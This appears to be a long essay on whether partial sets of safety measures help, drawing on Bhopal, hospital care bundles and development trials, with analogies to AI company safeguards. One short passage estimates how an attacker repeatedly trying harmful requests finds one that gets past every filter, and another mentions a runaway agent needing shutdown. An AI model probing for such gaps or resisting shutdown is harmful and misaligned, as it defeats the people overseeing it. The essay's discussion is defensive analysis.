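On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid, at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The mixture reacted, heated up and burst out as gas, which drifted over the shantytowns next to the plant. The official death toll is 3,787, and other estimates go as high as 25,000, according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014).

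The plant had several protections against such a release. The ministry's account describes their condition that night:

- The refrigeration that slowed any reaction in the tanks had been off for at least six months.
- The nitrogen pressure that kept contaminants out had been missing since 21 October.
- Nobody had checked the chemicals in the scrubber, a tower for neutralising escaping gas, since 23 October.
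- The flare, which should have burned whatever left the scrubber, was in pieces for maintenance.
- The temperature, pressure and level gauges were defective.
- The spare tank, which should have been empty, already held a tonne.

If the first four protections had each been out of action a tenth of the time, independently of one another, all four would have been out together only once in 10,000 times, so their failures evidently had something in common.

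Lack of money is the most obvious explanation for why the Bhopal plant's protections failed together. The plant was losing $4 million a year, and in 1983 a cost-cutting programme brought layoffs, less maintenance and fewer inspections. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development attributes the failed protections to these cuts. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) adds that the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, that the refrigeration unit's coolant had gone to another part of the plant, and that local managers had orders to close the plant and prepare it for sale. Those orders would have given the managers little reason to repair its equipment.

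Cost-cutting is a good explanation for why so many protections stayed out of service together, but a weaker one for why each of them stopped. Plans to shut down the refrigeration dated from January 1982, before the 1983 programme, and Union Carbide's safety auditors didn't oppose them. The plant put the scrubber on standby after production stopped, according to company findings quoted in Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide*. The scrubber was also too small for so much gas. *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (National Academies, 2012) attributes the flare's outage to a corroded pipe. Accounts differ on whether the flare had been out for a few days or three months.

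Some protections also stopped working because others had. Once the refrigeration was off, the high-temperature alarms rang constantly, so staff disconnected them. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains that the failure of a single pump could defeat several layers of protection.

Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, trace one such dependency to a saving made during construction. Union Carbide's standards required stainless steel, but the builders used cheaper carbon steel for the tanks' vent pipes. This was acceptable as long as nitrogen flowed through the pipes and kept out damp air. When the pumps that moved the chemical proved unreliable, operators began pushing it out with nitrogen pressure instead. To do this, they had to close the vent valves, which interrupted the flow of nitrogen through the pipes. The pipes rusted, and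 the rust helped form a solid that blocked them. Workers then washed out the solid with water, although water was the substance they most needed to keep away from the tank.

Bloch and Vaughen think washing of this kind probably caused the disaster. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, but Broughton says numerous independent sources have disputed that. Although the cause is disputed, Bloch and Vaughen's account illustrates how a cheaper replacement for a safety measure may work only while another part of the system stays the same.

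A budget can also link measures that have no technical connection. Suppose a company has three safety layers. Each fails 5% of the time in a normal year, but one year in five is lean, and the company cuts every team until each layer fails half the time. Averaged over all years, each layer fails 14% of the time, so a manager who assumes independence expects all three to fail together 0.27% of the time. They actually fail together 2.5% of the time, about nine times as often, and almost all of that risk comes in the lean years.

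Equal cuts weaken all three layers at once, though they may look fair to the teams. If the company could save the same amount by closing one layer and leaving the other two intact, the chance of a complete failure in a lean year would be 0.25% instead of 12.5%.

### Attackers look for the shared gap

An attacker, unlike water entering a tank whose refrigeration is off, can search for a request that gets past every filter. Suppose 1% of harmful requests get past both of a company's filters. Someone who tries 100 different ones at random has a 63% chance that at least one works, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts. After finding a request that works, the attacker can repeat it and tell others about it.

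Whether this kind of opponent can find the shared gap matters more than how large the gap is. A third filter with the same gap gives no protection, but a limit on the number of attempts might, because it doesn't depend on detecting that the request is harmful.

Attackers may also be hard to predict. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta) reports a laboratory experiment in which one player defended a whole network of targets while the other needed to capture only one. When the higher bid for a target always won it, attackers concentrated on a single random target more than 80% of the time. A defender who can't afford to protect every target has no good way to guess which one to leave unprotected.

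### When it makes sense to wait

One response is to protect a few routes and see where attacks come next. British banks did something like this, partly by accident. When they began to require a PIN for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card. The banks had expected some of this shift, but not its speed. Many later gave customers card readers for online payments.

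Böhme and Moore (2010) call this pattern the "iterated weakest link" and model it as a game. A defender faces 25 possible attacks and can pay to block any of them. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs to carry out, but the defender has only an estimate. The asset is worth $1 million, and the defender loses $25,000 to each successful attack.

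They compare a defender who must choose every defence at the start with one who can add more after each attack:

| Error in the defender's estimates | Defences, if there is one chance to buy | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

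With perfect knowledge, the defender blocks 11 attacks and no others are profitable. With slightly imperfect knowledge, the defender who can wait starts with fewer defences and suffers more attacks, but wastes less money defending routes nobody would have used. This defender earns a 53% return on security spending, compared with 31% for the defender who has to decide everything at once.

When the error is large, a defender who has only one chance to buy defences does best to buy none, because any small set will probably miss the weakest point. A defender who can add more later still buys seven at the start. An incomplete set is therefore worth buying in this game largely because the defender can extend it.

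Testing before release can reduce the need to wait. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to include security work during development. This work reduces the defender's uncertainty about a product's flaws and raises the attacker's costs. An AI company could likewise use evaluations to find out which of its agents' permissions to restrict first.

However, waiting works only if the company can notice an attack, work out how it happened and still have money to block the route. It therefore needs monitoring and incident response from the start, even if it postpones other defences. It also has to survive the first loss. In the model, an attack takes 2.5% of the asset's value, and the defender then gets another turn.

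Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, and they note that governments may have to intervene when poor security harms other people. A company that loses £5,000 to a payment agent's mistake can lower the agent's payment limit the next day. If someone steals a dangerous model's weights and publishes them, the company can fix the weakness the thief used, but it can't retrieve the published weights.

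## Does a partly followed bundle still help patients?

Most of the figures used so far to compare full and partial sets of measures are invented or come from mathematical models. But many hospitals record which precautions staff took and which patients later fell ill, so researchers can use real data to check whether taking some of the precautions is better than taking none.

A care bundle is a short list of such precautions. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American nonprofit, developed the idea in 2001. IHI's *What Is a Bundle?* defines a bundle as generally three to five evidence-based practices that improve results when staff perform them "collectively and reliably".

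One of the first bundles was for central lines, tubes that carry drugs and fluids into a large vein. Bacteria can get into the blood along the tube. The bundle asks staff to do five things:

- wash their hands
- use full sterile barriers, such as gowns and drapes
- clean the skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic
- choose a suitable vein, avoiding the one in the groin in adults
- check every day whether the patient still needs the line

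### Why the designers wanted all of it

The bundle's designers explain their reasoning in *Using Care Bundles to Improve Health Care Quality* (Resar, Griffin and colleagues, 2012). Most doctors and nurses in the first 13 hospitals assumed that their patients were already getting this care. But when they counted, some intensive care units found that only 10% to 20% of patients had received every element.

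The designers thought that the all-or-none score would push staff to reorganise their work. A unit can improve one element by reminding one nurse, but delivering all five to every patient requires doctors and nurses to plan together. Resar and colleagues expected this teamwork to make care more reliable than it had been when units worked on one element at a time.

This argument is about how staff behave, and it doesn't require the precautions to strengthen one another. The designers chose elements that staff could carry out separately. If a doctor forgets the chlorhexidine, staff can still take the other four precautions. The designers define a bundle as a set of elements that give better results together than individually, but this is also true of substitutes, such as two filters that each stop half of the harmful requests.

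Later guidance is often stricter. ISID's *GUIDE TO INFECTION CONTROL IN THE HEALTHCARE SETTING* advises staff to follow each element for every patient, always.

### Central lines in American hospitals

In *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units* (2011), Furuya, Dick and colleagues surveyed infection-control managers at 250 hospitals. The 312 intensive care units for which they obtained infection rates averaged 2.1 infections per 1,000 line-days. A line-day is one day that one patient has a central line.

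About half of the units had a written bundle policy, but units with a policy had no fewer infections than units without one. Monitoring compliance didn't help either if compliance was below 95%. Of the units that monitored the whole bundle, only 38% reported reaching that level.

Units that reliably followed at least one element had fewer infections. Furuya and colleagues estimated that an average unit that followed no element reliably would cut its infections by 38%, from about 2.7 to 1.7 per 1,000 line-days, if it carried out just one element at least 95% of the time.

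The 38% estimate leaves out chlorhexidine, and the researchers measured hand-washing separately, so "at least one element" means sterile barriers, choice of vein or the daily check. They had reasons to treat chlorhexidine differently, including evidence that it works less well against some microbes. But including it also weakened the result, so the estimate comes from the more favourable version of the analysis. Chlorhexidine works in many other studies, and the researchers suggest that busy staff may not have let it dry before inserting the line.

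Units that followed every element did not have significantly fewer infections than units that followed some or none. But few units followed the full bundle, and the result is compatible with anything from 2.2 fewer infections per 1,000 line-days to 1.5 more. The comparison group also included units that already followed one or two elements reliably. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that a unit can benefit without the full bundle, but it can't show that the remaining elements are useless.

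The 95% threshold is harder to explain. Furuya and colleagues found no benefit in units that used sterile barriers for 85% of patients, but if the barriers protect each patient separately, those units should have gotten roughly 85% of the benefit.

One possible explanation is that staff skip precautions when patients most need them. Suppose doctors omit the barriers only in emergencies, and emergencies account for 15% of lines but 40% of infections. The unit would report 85% compliance, but the barriers would do nothing to prevent that 40% of infections. An AI company could have the same problem if its engineers isolate every routine test but skip isolation when a deadline is close.

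Other explanations are more mundane. Managers chose from broad categories, such as "usually", and some may have overestimated compliance. A unit that can show 95% compliance may also be better organised in other ways.

### A larger survey five years later

The follow-up, *Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infection Reduction and Bundle Compliance in Intensive Care Units* (Furuya, Dick and colleagues, 2016), covered 984 intensive care units in 632 hospitals. It again found no benefit from a written policy alone. It also found none from bundle compliance below 75%. The first survey's threshold was 95%, which may be partly due to its smaller sample.

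Reliable compliance with one element was associated with 23% fewer infections (plausible range 8% to 36%), and compliance of at least 95% with all five was associated with 33% fewer (23% to 41%). The reduction with one element was about 70% of the reduction with the full bundle, but the ranges overlap, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

Both results count against the second position, that an incomplete set is worth little or nothing. If the central-line bundle depended on every element, most of the improvement should have come with the last one.

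The first step looks suspiciously large, though. If five independent precautions each prevented 23% of infections, all five together would prevent 73%, not 33%. The precautions may overlap heavily, leaving less for each additional one to prevent. Or a unit that does one thing reliably may also do many other useful things that no survey covers.

### Counting precautions in Dutch operations

The American surveys compare whole units, while the Dutch records link each patient's infection to the precautions taken during that patient's operation.

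In 2008, Dutch hospitals introduced a bundle to prevent infections in surgical wounds. It had four elements:

- give antibiotics according to the hospital's guidelines
- don't remove hair from the site, or use clippers if it has to go
- keep the patient's temperature normal
- keep the number of times the operating-room door opens below an agreed limit

*Adhering to a national surgical care bundle* (Koek, Hopmans and colleagues, 2017) analysed 62,486 operations for which hospitals had reported on all four measures. It gives its results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of infection in one group by the odds in another. The odds are the number of patients who get an infection divided by the number who don't. If 20 patients in 1,000 are infected, the odds are 20 to 980, or about 0.0204. An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower those odds to about 0.0129, which is 12.7 infections per 1,000 patients.

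When an event is this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks. Koek and colleagues confirmed that this held in their data, so an odds ratio of 0.63 means about 37% fewer infections.

The first two columns of the table give their comparisons of full compliance with each lower level. The last column converts these into numbers of infections, assuming that 20 patients in 1,000 would be infected if staff took none of the precautions.

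| Precautions taken | Odds ratio for all four compared with this number | Infections per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 20.0 |
| One | 0.69 | 18.3 |
| Two | 0.78 | 16.2 |
| Three | 0.82 | 15.4 |
| Four | – | 12.7 |

On these figures, patients who received two precautions got about half of the full benefit, and those who received three got a little over 60%. The fourth precaution appears to add the most, but the estimates are too imprecise to be confident of that. The plausible range for the odds ratio comparing four precautions with three is 0.68 to 0.997, so the fourth might add a large benefit or almost none.

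Koek and colleagues also calculated an average odds ratio of 0.87 for each further precaution, which means 13% lower odds of infection. They take this steady improvement as support for following the whole bundle. It supports following part of the bundle at least as well, since a surgical team that can't manage the fourth precaution still has good reason to take the other three.

The count gives the four precautions equal weight, but their effects differed. After adjusting for the other precautions, avoiding hair removal was associated with 24% fewer infections and limiting door openings with 21% fewer. The effect of temperature was smaller and uncertain. Following the antibiotic guidelines made no detectable difference, probably because a patient who received the right drug a few minutes too early could be counted as a failure, and most patients counted as failures still got antibiotics.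 A team that records a nearly complete measure as missing will underestimate its effect.

### Programmes to improve sepsis care

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment has to start quickly. The bundle most hospitals used from 2004 gave staff six hours to complete seven tasks, including taking blood cultures, starting antibiotics, giving fluids, and reaching targets for pressure and oxygen in the large veins. A second bundle covered the first 24 hours.

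*Effect of Performance Improvement Programs on Compliance with Sepsis Bundles and Mortality* (Damiani, Donati and colleagues, 2015) combined 50 studies of programmes that trained staff or changed procedures to get these bundles to more patients. The programmes quadrupled the odds that a patient received the complete six-hour bundle, and the odds of death were about a third lower (odds ratio 0.66).

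Death from sepsis is common, so an odds ratio exaggerates the change in risk. If 30% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.66 means that 22% die, a reduction of about a quarter rather than a third.

The true effect is probably smaller. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and small studies are more likely to produce them by chance. Damiani and colleagues found signs of this publication bias. When they used a standard method to estimate the missing results, the odds ratio rose to 0.77, equivalent to deaths falling from 30% to 25%. Studies in a single hospital also found larger benefits than studies in several. For the 24-hour bundle, the same correction reduced the improvement in compliance so much that it might have been due to chance.

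Damiani and colleagues didn't compare patients who received part of a bundle with those who received all of it, so their review can't show whether partial compliance helps. They suggest that the programmes may have worked by making staff more alert to sepsis rather than through the bundle itself. In Europe, the programmes roughly doubled the odds of full compliance with the six-hour bundle without a clear reduction in deaths.

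Some of the bundle was also wrong. The 24-hour version included a drug, drotrecogin alfa, that the manufacturer later withdrew because it showed no consistent survival benefit. Two large randomised trials then cast doubt on the pressure and oxygen targets. A hospital that skipped those elements in 2005 would have scored zero for compliance, but its patients would probably have done no worse. The all-or-none rule relies on the people who wrote the list having chosen well. That is a bigger assumption in AI safety, where there is much less evidence for each measure.

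### What staff leave out

Partial compliance is still normal. *Incidence, Compliance, and Risk Factor Associated with Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infection (CLABSI)* reports average compliance of 65% with a central-line bundle in intensive care at three Malaysian hospitals in 2022 and 2023.

Gilhooly, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Barriers and facilitators to the successful development, implementation and evaluation*, reviewed 99 studies of bundles in acute hospital care outside intensive care units. They classified 387 bundle elements as simple or complex and found that staff followed the complex ones less closely than the simple ones.

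They also found lower compliance with longer bundles. This is partly arithmetic because, as in Kremer's chain, each extra step lowers the chance that staff complete them all. But longer bundles may also be harder to carry out. Gilhooly and colleagues cite research on a six-part sepsis bundle in which each task looked simple, but staff had to decide what to do first and fit all six into a busy shift.

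Hospitals with better compliance more often had teams from several professions, a named champion for the bundle, and repeated small trials with feedback. Those with low compliance relied more on posters and other reminders. Hospitals may put up posters because compliance is poor, so this doesn't prove that posters fail. Gilhooly and colleagues rated 23 of the 99 studies as poor, and only 53 reported compliance with the whole bundle.

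Staff don't drop elements at random; they tend to drop the complex ones. If those elements prevent the most harm, a team that does four of five may be missing more than a fifth of the protection. At an AI company, turning on logging is simple, but reading the logs and judging whether an agent's behaviour is dangerous is complex, so we should expect the judging to lapse first.

### Do bundles help, or do good hospitals use them?

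None of the comparisons between full and partial compliance comes from an experiment. As with the steel plants and the certified companies, the hospitals that comply most may be better run, and would then have fewer infections anyway.

The studies show signs of this. In the 2016 survey, hospitals with better-resourced infection-prevention departments had fewer central-line infections. In the Dutch study, limiting door openings was associated with a clear reduction in infections. The experts had included that measure without good evidence, as a proxy for general discipline. Koek and colleagues think it made teams more attentive to everything else, but it may equally be that teams who were already attentive opened the door less often.

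Pneumonia fell by 44.5% in 35 intensive care units that achieved over 95% compliance with an early bundle for patients on ventilators. This surprised the bundle's designers, because two of its four elements prevent stomach ulcers and blood clots and have very little to do with pneumonia. Resar and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the checklists, daily goals and joint ward rounds that staff introduced to achieve compliance.

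But good management can't easily explain all of the difference in central-line infections. In their 2011 study, Furuya and colleagues found that units that followed the central-line bundle did not have less ventilator pneumonia, which the bundle doesn't target. If these units were better at everything, or if their managers were exaggerating all their results, reported pneumonia rates should have been lower too. However, the survey was too small to measure the effect of the full bundle, so it could also have missed a modest difference in pneumonia.

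The Dutch analysis also allowed for differences between hospitals and between groups of surgeons, so its results don't depend only on good hospitals doing better than bad ones. A difficult operation could still have caused both the infection and the missed precautions, because it lasts longer and people go in and out of the room more often. Koek and colleagues tested for this using the length of the operation and the patient's condition, and neither changed the results much.

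Some of the benefit is probably real, but the percentages are likely too high. That uncertainty doesn't support the second position. Good management could explain why units with one reliable element did better than units with none, in which case one element might help little. It could equally explain the extra ten percentage points for units that followed all five, in which case completing the bundle would add little.

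The studies provide less evidence on the third position. None found that patients who received part of a bundle did worse than those who received none of it, but the studies weren't designed to look for that.

### A few things always, or many things sometimes

A unit can fall short by omitting elements of the bundle or by not applying it to every patient. An all-or-none score counts both as the same failure, but the American surveys suggest that their consequences differ. Units that carried out one element almost every time had fewer infections, while units that followed the bundle only some of the time had no measurable benefit.

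Suppose each precaution prevents 13% of infections, the Dutch average. A team that takes two precautions for every patient prevents 24% of infections, and so does a team that takes each of four precautions for a random half of its patients. If taking fewer precautions reliably really is better than taking more of them inconsistently, the reason must be something this calculation leaves out, such as omissions that cluster in emergencies.

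Lapses are also easier to notice in a measure that staff always follow. If every test at an AI company runs in isolation, an engineer who sees one with an internet connection knows that something is wrong, but nobody will question it if half of the tests have one. Noticing lapses matters more for an AI company than for a hospital, which can track its infection rate. Serious AI accidents are rare enough that a company may have no outcome to track, and will have to rely on counting how often staff carry out the measure.

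Applying two measures to every test run also ensures that no run is completely unprotected. If a company instead applies each of four measures to a random half of its runs, one run in 16 will have no protection on average, and there is a 72% chance that at least one of 20 runs will have none. This difference matters most when a single failure can do all the damage, as with stolen model weights.

Patchy compliance does the most damage to measures that work best together. If a company logs half of its runs and has an engineer on duty for half, chosen independently, only a quarter of the runs have both. Scheduling the engineer for the logged runs would raise that to half at no extra cost.

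## What happens when a programme is cut to save money?

Hospitals chose how closely to follow their bundles, so the careful ones may have had fewer infections anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem. If a lottery decides whether each school gets a full programme, a cheaper version or nothing, the three groups should differ only by chance at the start. Researchers have run such trials in schools and villages in poor countries, where tight budgets make cuts tempting.

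### A cheaper literacy programme in Uganda

Mango Tree, a Ugandan company that makes educational tools, designed a programme to teach first-graders to read and write in their own language, Leblango. *Making the Grade* (Kerwin and Thornton, 2019) tested it in 38 government schools in the 2013 school year.

In the full version, Mango Tree's own trainers taught the teachers at three residential courses and six Saturday workshops. Teachers received scripted lesson plans and textbooks, and their classes received wall clocks and a slate for every pupil. Someone visited each teacher five times a term to watch a lesson and give feedback. This version cost $19.88 per pupil.

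The reduced-cost version kept the language, the teaching method, the lesson plans and the books. Mango Tree trained government tutors, who then trained the teachers. Visits fell from five a term to two, and the slates and clocks were dropped. The cost fell by 64%, to $7.14.

The two versions differed on only three of the 51 indicators that researchers use to describe teacher-training programmes. Kerwin and Thornton compared every pair among 26 such programmes and found no pair more alike than these two. The typical pair differed on about half the indicators.

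The researchers tested 1,481 pupils at the start and end of the year and measured the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. On letter names, for example, pupils in schools without the programme averaged about 6, with a standard deviation of 9.4. A gain of one standard deviation would raise that average to just over 15.

| Test | Full version | Reduced-cost version |
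|---|---|---|
| Letter names | +1.01 | +0.41 |
| Reading overall | +0.64 | +0.13 |
| Writing one's given name | +1.31 | +0.45 |
| Writing overall | +0.45 | −0.16 |
| Story: voice | +0.15 | −0.31 |
| Story: presentation | +0.14 | −0.33 |

The cheaper version cost about a third as much as the full programme and produced about a fifth of the gain in reading. That gain and the fall in overall writing are both small enough to be due to chance. But pupils in the reduced-cost schools scored lower on all seven aspects of story-writing than pupils in schools with no programme. The differences in voice and presentation are unlikely to be due to chance, even after correcting for the number of tests.

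This result is rare experimental support for the third position, that a partial set can be worse than none. But the loss was small in absolute terms. Examiners marked each aspect of the story on a five-point scale, and pupils without the programme averaged only 0.18 points for presentation. The cheaper version lowered that average by about 0.13 points. Few of these first-graders could write a story under any version, so their scores had little room to fall.

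A charity with about $2,000 could give the full version to 100 pupils or the cheaper one to 280. Multiplying the average effect by the number of pupils gives a rough total for each choice:

| Total gain, in standard deviations | 100 pupils, full version | 280 pupils, reduced-cost version |
|---|---|---|
| Letter names | 101 | 114 |
| Reading overall | 64 | 36 |
| Writing overall | 45 | −45 |

A charity that tested only letter names would choose the cheaper version and believe it had made the money go further.

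### Which cut did the damage?

The lottery assigned whole packages to schools, so the trial can't show which of the cuts mattered. Kerwin and Thornton offer three explanations for the fall in story-writing.

Teachers may have shifted their effort. If the programme made letters much easier to teach but stories hardly any easier, a teacher who cares about both might spend more of the lesson on letters. Or the other parts of the programme may have worked less well without the slates. It's also possible that new methods make teachers worse before they make them better, and that teachers with only two visits a term never got past the bad stage.

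Classroom observers found some support for each. Pupils in both versions spent a similar share of their lessons writing, so a lack of writing time doesn't explain the gap. Pupils in the full version wrote on slates more and composed more of their own text, while those in the reduced-cost version spent more time tracing letters in the air. The reduced-cost pupils also seemed to spend less time writing sentences than pupils with no programme, though that difference could be chance. For each hour of writing, they learned about two thirds as much as pupils with no programme.

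Kerwin and Thornton also tried to predict test scores from what the observers saw. Simple sums of classroom behaviours explained less than 4% of the gap in writing scores between the two versions, while a machine-learning method that allowed behaviours to interact explained up to 43%. This supports the idea of complements only weakly, because a second method that also allowed interactions predicted writing scores hardly better than the simple sums did, and the classroom behaviours were not randomly assigned.

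If the missing slates were the problem, removing them was a bad way to save money. Slates and clocks accounted for only $1.29 of the $12.74 saved per pupil, and restoring them would have raised the cost of the cheaper version to just $8.43. Most of the saving came from cutting training and visits. A manager who cuts whatever looks least essential can easily remove something cheap that the expensive parts need.

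The change of trainers may have mattered more than any missing part. Kerwin and Thornton cite a Kenyan trial by Bold and colleagues (2018), in which a programme raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations when a charity ran it and had no effect when the government did. An AI company makes a similar change when it replaces an outside testing team with its own busy engineers, even though its list of measures stays the same.

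One year in 38 schools is also weak evidence of harm. *Reading for Life* (Buhl-Wiggers, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) describes that trial as an initial pilot for a larger one, which compared the same three arms in 128 schools and followed pupils for three years from 2014. It reports that the programme raised reading in the local language by 1.2 standard deviations, and that 58% of the gain remained five to six years after the programme ended. A second year of practice could have repaired the damage to story-writing if the cause was a temporary dip in teaching, but not if it was a lack of slates.

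### Money and motives in Tanzanian schools

To test whether two measures are complements, researchers need at least four groups: one with neither measure, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. The Ugandan trial did not have all four. *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that did, in 350 Tanzanian schools.

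Seventy schools received a grant of about $6 per pupil, to spend as they chose. In another 70, teachers earned a bonus for each pupil who passed a test in basic skills. A third group of 70 had both, and 140 had neither. After two years, grants alone had not improved test scores. There was some evidence that bonuses alone had helped. Schools with both did clearly better, by about 0.2 standard deviations on tests that didn't affect teachers' pay.

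The test of complementarity uses the same subtraction as the formula for I, with test scores in place of harm:

I = Y(both) − Y(grants) − Y(bonuses) + Y(neither)

Y is the average score in each group. In Tanzania, the value of I was positive and too large to be explained by chance. A likely explanation is that a grant buys books but gives teachers no new incentive to use them well, while a bonus provides that incentive without buying any books.

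I is harder to measure than the effect of a single programme because its estimate depends on four uncertain averages instead of two. With these group sizes, its margin of error is about one and a half times as wide as the margin for grants alone. A smaller trial could easily have missed the interaction, so a study that reports no complementarity may have had too few schools. Kerwin and Thornton count this trial among three that found complementarities in education, and cite one by List and colleagues that did not.

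The result doesn't support the second position in its strict form, since bonuses alone may have done some good. But the order of adoption matters. A government that could afford only one programme should have started with the bonuses. One that started with grants, as many do, would have seen no benefit until it added the bonuses.

### Livestock without coaching in Ghana

The "graduation" programme is meant to lift very poor households out of poverty permanently. Over about two years, each household receives livestock or another income-earning asset, training, regular visits from a coach, money for food, and help with saving. In trials across six countries, including Ghana, participating households were consuming about 5% more than others a year after the programme ended.

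Each household costs a lot to serve, and cutting the coach's visits is an obvious way to save money. In Ghana, Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues therefore gave some households only the asset and others only a savings account, with a collector who visited to take deposits. Their *Unpacking a Multi-Faceted Program to Build Sustainable Income for the Very Poor* (2018) reports that neither part alone produced results like those of the full programme.

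The trial rules out two cheap substitutes for the programme, but it doesn't show that the programme needs every part. The asset may need the coaching. A goat needs feed and medicine, and a hungry family may have to sell it. But no group received the coaching, training and food money without the asset. Those parts might have done nearly as much by themselves, in which case the money spent on livestock was wasted.

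### Water, toilets and soap in Bangladesh and Kenya

Two large trials called WASH Benefits had the opposite result. In Bangladesh, Luby, Rahman and colleagues (2018) enrolled 5,551 pregnant women and followed their children for two years. They randomly assigned groups of neighbouring households to receive chlorine for their drinking water, better latrines, handwashing stations with soap, all three, or nothing. Other groups received food supplements for the children. Mothers then reported whether their children had had diarrhoea in the past week.

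| Measures | Children with diarrhoea | Share of diarrhoea removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | – |
| Water treatment | 4.9% | 14% |
| Latrines | 3.5% | 39% |
| Handwashing | 3.5% | 39% |
| All three | 3.9% | 32% |

If the effects of the three measures had simply added up, together they would have removed about 91% of the diarrhoea. They removed 32%, no better than latrines or soap alone. The measures look like strong substitutes. Germs from faeces reach a child through hands, water and soil, and once a family blocks one of these routes, blocking the others may prevent little more diarrhoea. A village with money for only one measure would have lost nothing by leaving out the other two.

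The trial's reliance on mothers' reports could produce the same pattern. Mothers knew what they had received, and a grateful mother may forget to mention a mild case. If gifts of any size lowered reports by a similar amount, the single measures would look as good as the full set. Food supplements also cut reported diarrhoea to 3.5%. This may be because better-fed children resist infection, but reporting bias could also explain it.

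In Kenya, Null, Stewart and colleagues (2018) ran a similar trial with 8,246 women. About 27% of children in the comparison group had diarrhoea in the previous week, and none of the measures reduced it, whether alone or together. Promoters visited about once a month in Kenya, compared with about six times a month in Bangladesh. The water, the germs and the families also differed, so the number of visits may not explain the different results, but support is also what the Ugandan programme cut most heavily.

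### Testing every combination

The WASH trials had no group with soap and latrines but no chlorine. A factorial trial avoids such gaps by testing every combination. With two components it has four groups, as in Tanzania. Each further component doubles the number of groups, because every existing combination must be tested with and without it. Three components need eight groups, five need 32, and ten need 1,024.

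The number of participants need not double. Suppose 320 people take part in a factorial trial of five components, with ten people assigned to each of the 32 combinations. Ten people are too few for researchers to learn much about any one combination. But 160 of the 320 have the first component and 160 don't, and the other four components are equally common in both halves, so researchers can compare the two. They can then divide the same 320 people by the second component, and so on. Five separate trials of the same precision would need 1,600 people.

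This efficiency applies to average effects. The margin of error for an interaction between two components is twice as wide, so measuring it as precisely would take four times as many people. It is also hard to run 32 versions of a programme without mixing them up. Researchers can run a carefully chosen half of the groups, but then they cannot tell some effects apart. With three components and four groups, for instance, the effect of the first can look exactly like an interaction between the other two. Running only half of the groups is therefore risky when the components may be complements.

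Linda Collins, a researcher in behavioural health, built what she calls the multiphase optimisation strategy around the factorial trial. *Optimization of Behavioral, Biobehavioral, and Biomedical Interventions* (2018) sets out three phases. Researchers first choose candidate components and set a goal, such as the best result for under $50 a person. They then run an experiment, often a factorial trial, to estimate what each component and combination contributes, and pick the best package within the limit. Finally, they test that package against a comparison group in a new trial, because when a package is chosen as the best of many noisy results, part of its apparent advantage is usually due to chance.

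Here is how the middle phase might work, with invented numbers. A company wants to stop its staff pasting customer records into public chatbots. It is considering an on-screen warning (£4 per employee), a private chatbot (£10), and training in how to use that chatbot (£6), but it can spend only £16 per employee. It randomly assigns teams to the eight possible combinations of these measures and counts the incidents per 100 employees each month.

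| Components | Cost per employee | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 20 |
| Warning | £4 | 15 |
| Training | £6 | 20 |
| Private chatbot | £10 | 18 |
| Warning and training | £10 | 15 |
| Warning and private chatbot | £14 | 13 |
| Private chatbot and training | £16 | 8 |
| All three | £20 | 6 |

A manager who tested each measure separately would buy the warning first, reject the training because it does nothing by itself, and end up with the warning and the private chatbot, which would leave 13 incidents. The best package within the budget cuts incidents to eight. It includes the training and leaves out the warning, even though the warning is the most effective component by itself. Adding the warning would cost another £4 and prevent only two more incidents, so the company loses little by stopping at £16.

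### Which programmes survived the cuts

Soap and latrines in Bangladesh were each effective on their own, while the asset in Ghana, the grant in Tanzania and the cheaper lessons in Uganda were not. One plausible explanation is that less has to happen after soap or a latrine is provided for it to work. Soap removes germs from a child's hands whether or not the family has a latrine, but a grant raises test scores only if teachers buy something useful and teach well with it.

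The kind of cut may matter as well. The Bangladeshi families who received only handwashing stations still had frequent visits from a promoter, so their one measure kept its support. The Ugandan schools kept almost every item on the list but lost much of the support for those items. This evidence suggests that an organisation that needs to save money would do better to drop a whole measure than to reduce training and follow-up for all of them. Four programmes can't establish such a rule, though, and the Kenyan results on their own give no reason to think that soap works without other measures.

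For AI safety, the comparison suggests that a read-only permission will keep working when other measures are cut, but a monitoring dashboard may not. A trial could hardly confirm this by counting serious accidents, because they are much rarer than the outcomes measured in the trials above, such as wrong answers and illness in children. Suppose one company in 100 has a serious AI accident each year, and a measure halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 companies with the measure and 4,700 without it for a year. Detecting an interaction between two measures would take far more companies.

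A company can still run experiments on events that happen often. It could randomly assign its engineers to have training, a written procedure, both or neither, then send them harmless test alerts and count how many they answer within ten minutes. Four hundred alerts would give 100 for each combination, enough to show a large interaction.

A company risks optimising for what it can count. The cheaper version of the Ugandan programme looked like good value when judged on letter names, but it worsened results on stories. Similarly, a company may find it easy to speed up replies to test alerts without making anyone better at stopping a runaway agent. The method would also discard any measure that matters only in a disaster. A plan for shutting down every agent at once contributes nothing to the results in a year without a serious incident, so a company that chose its package by Collins's second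 phase alone would cut it.

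## What happened at AI companies in 2026

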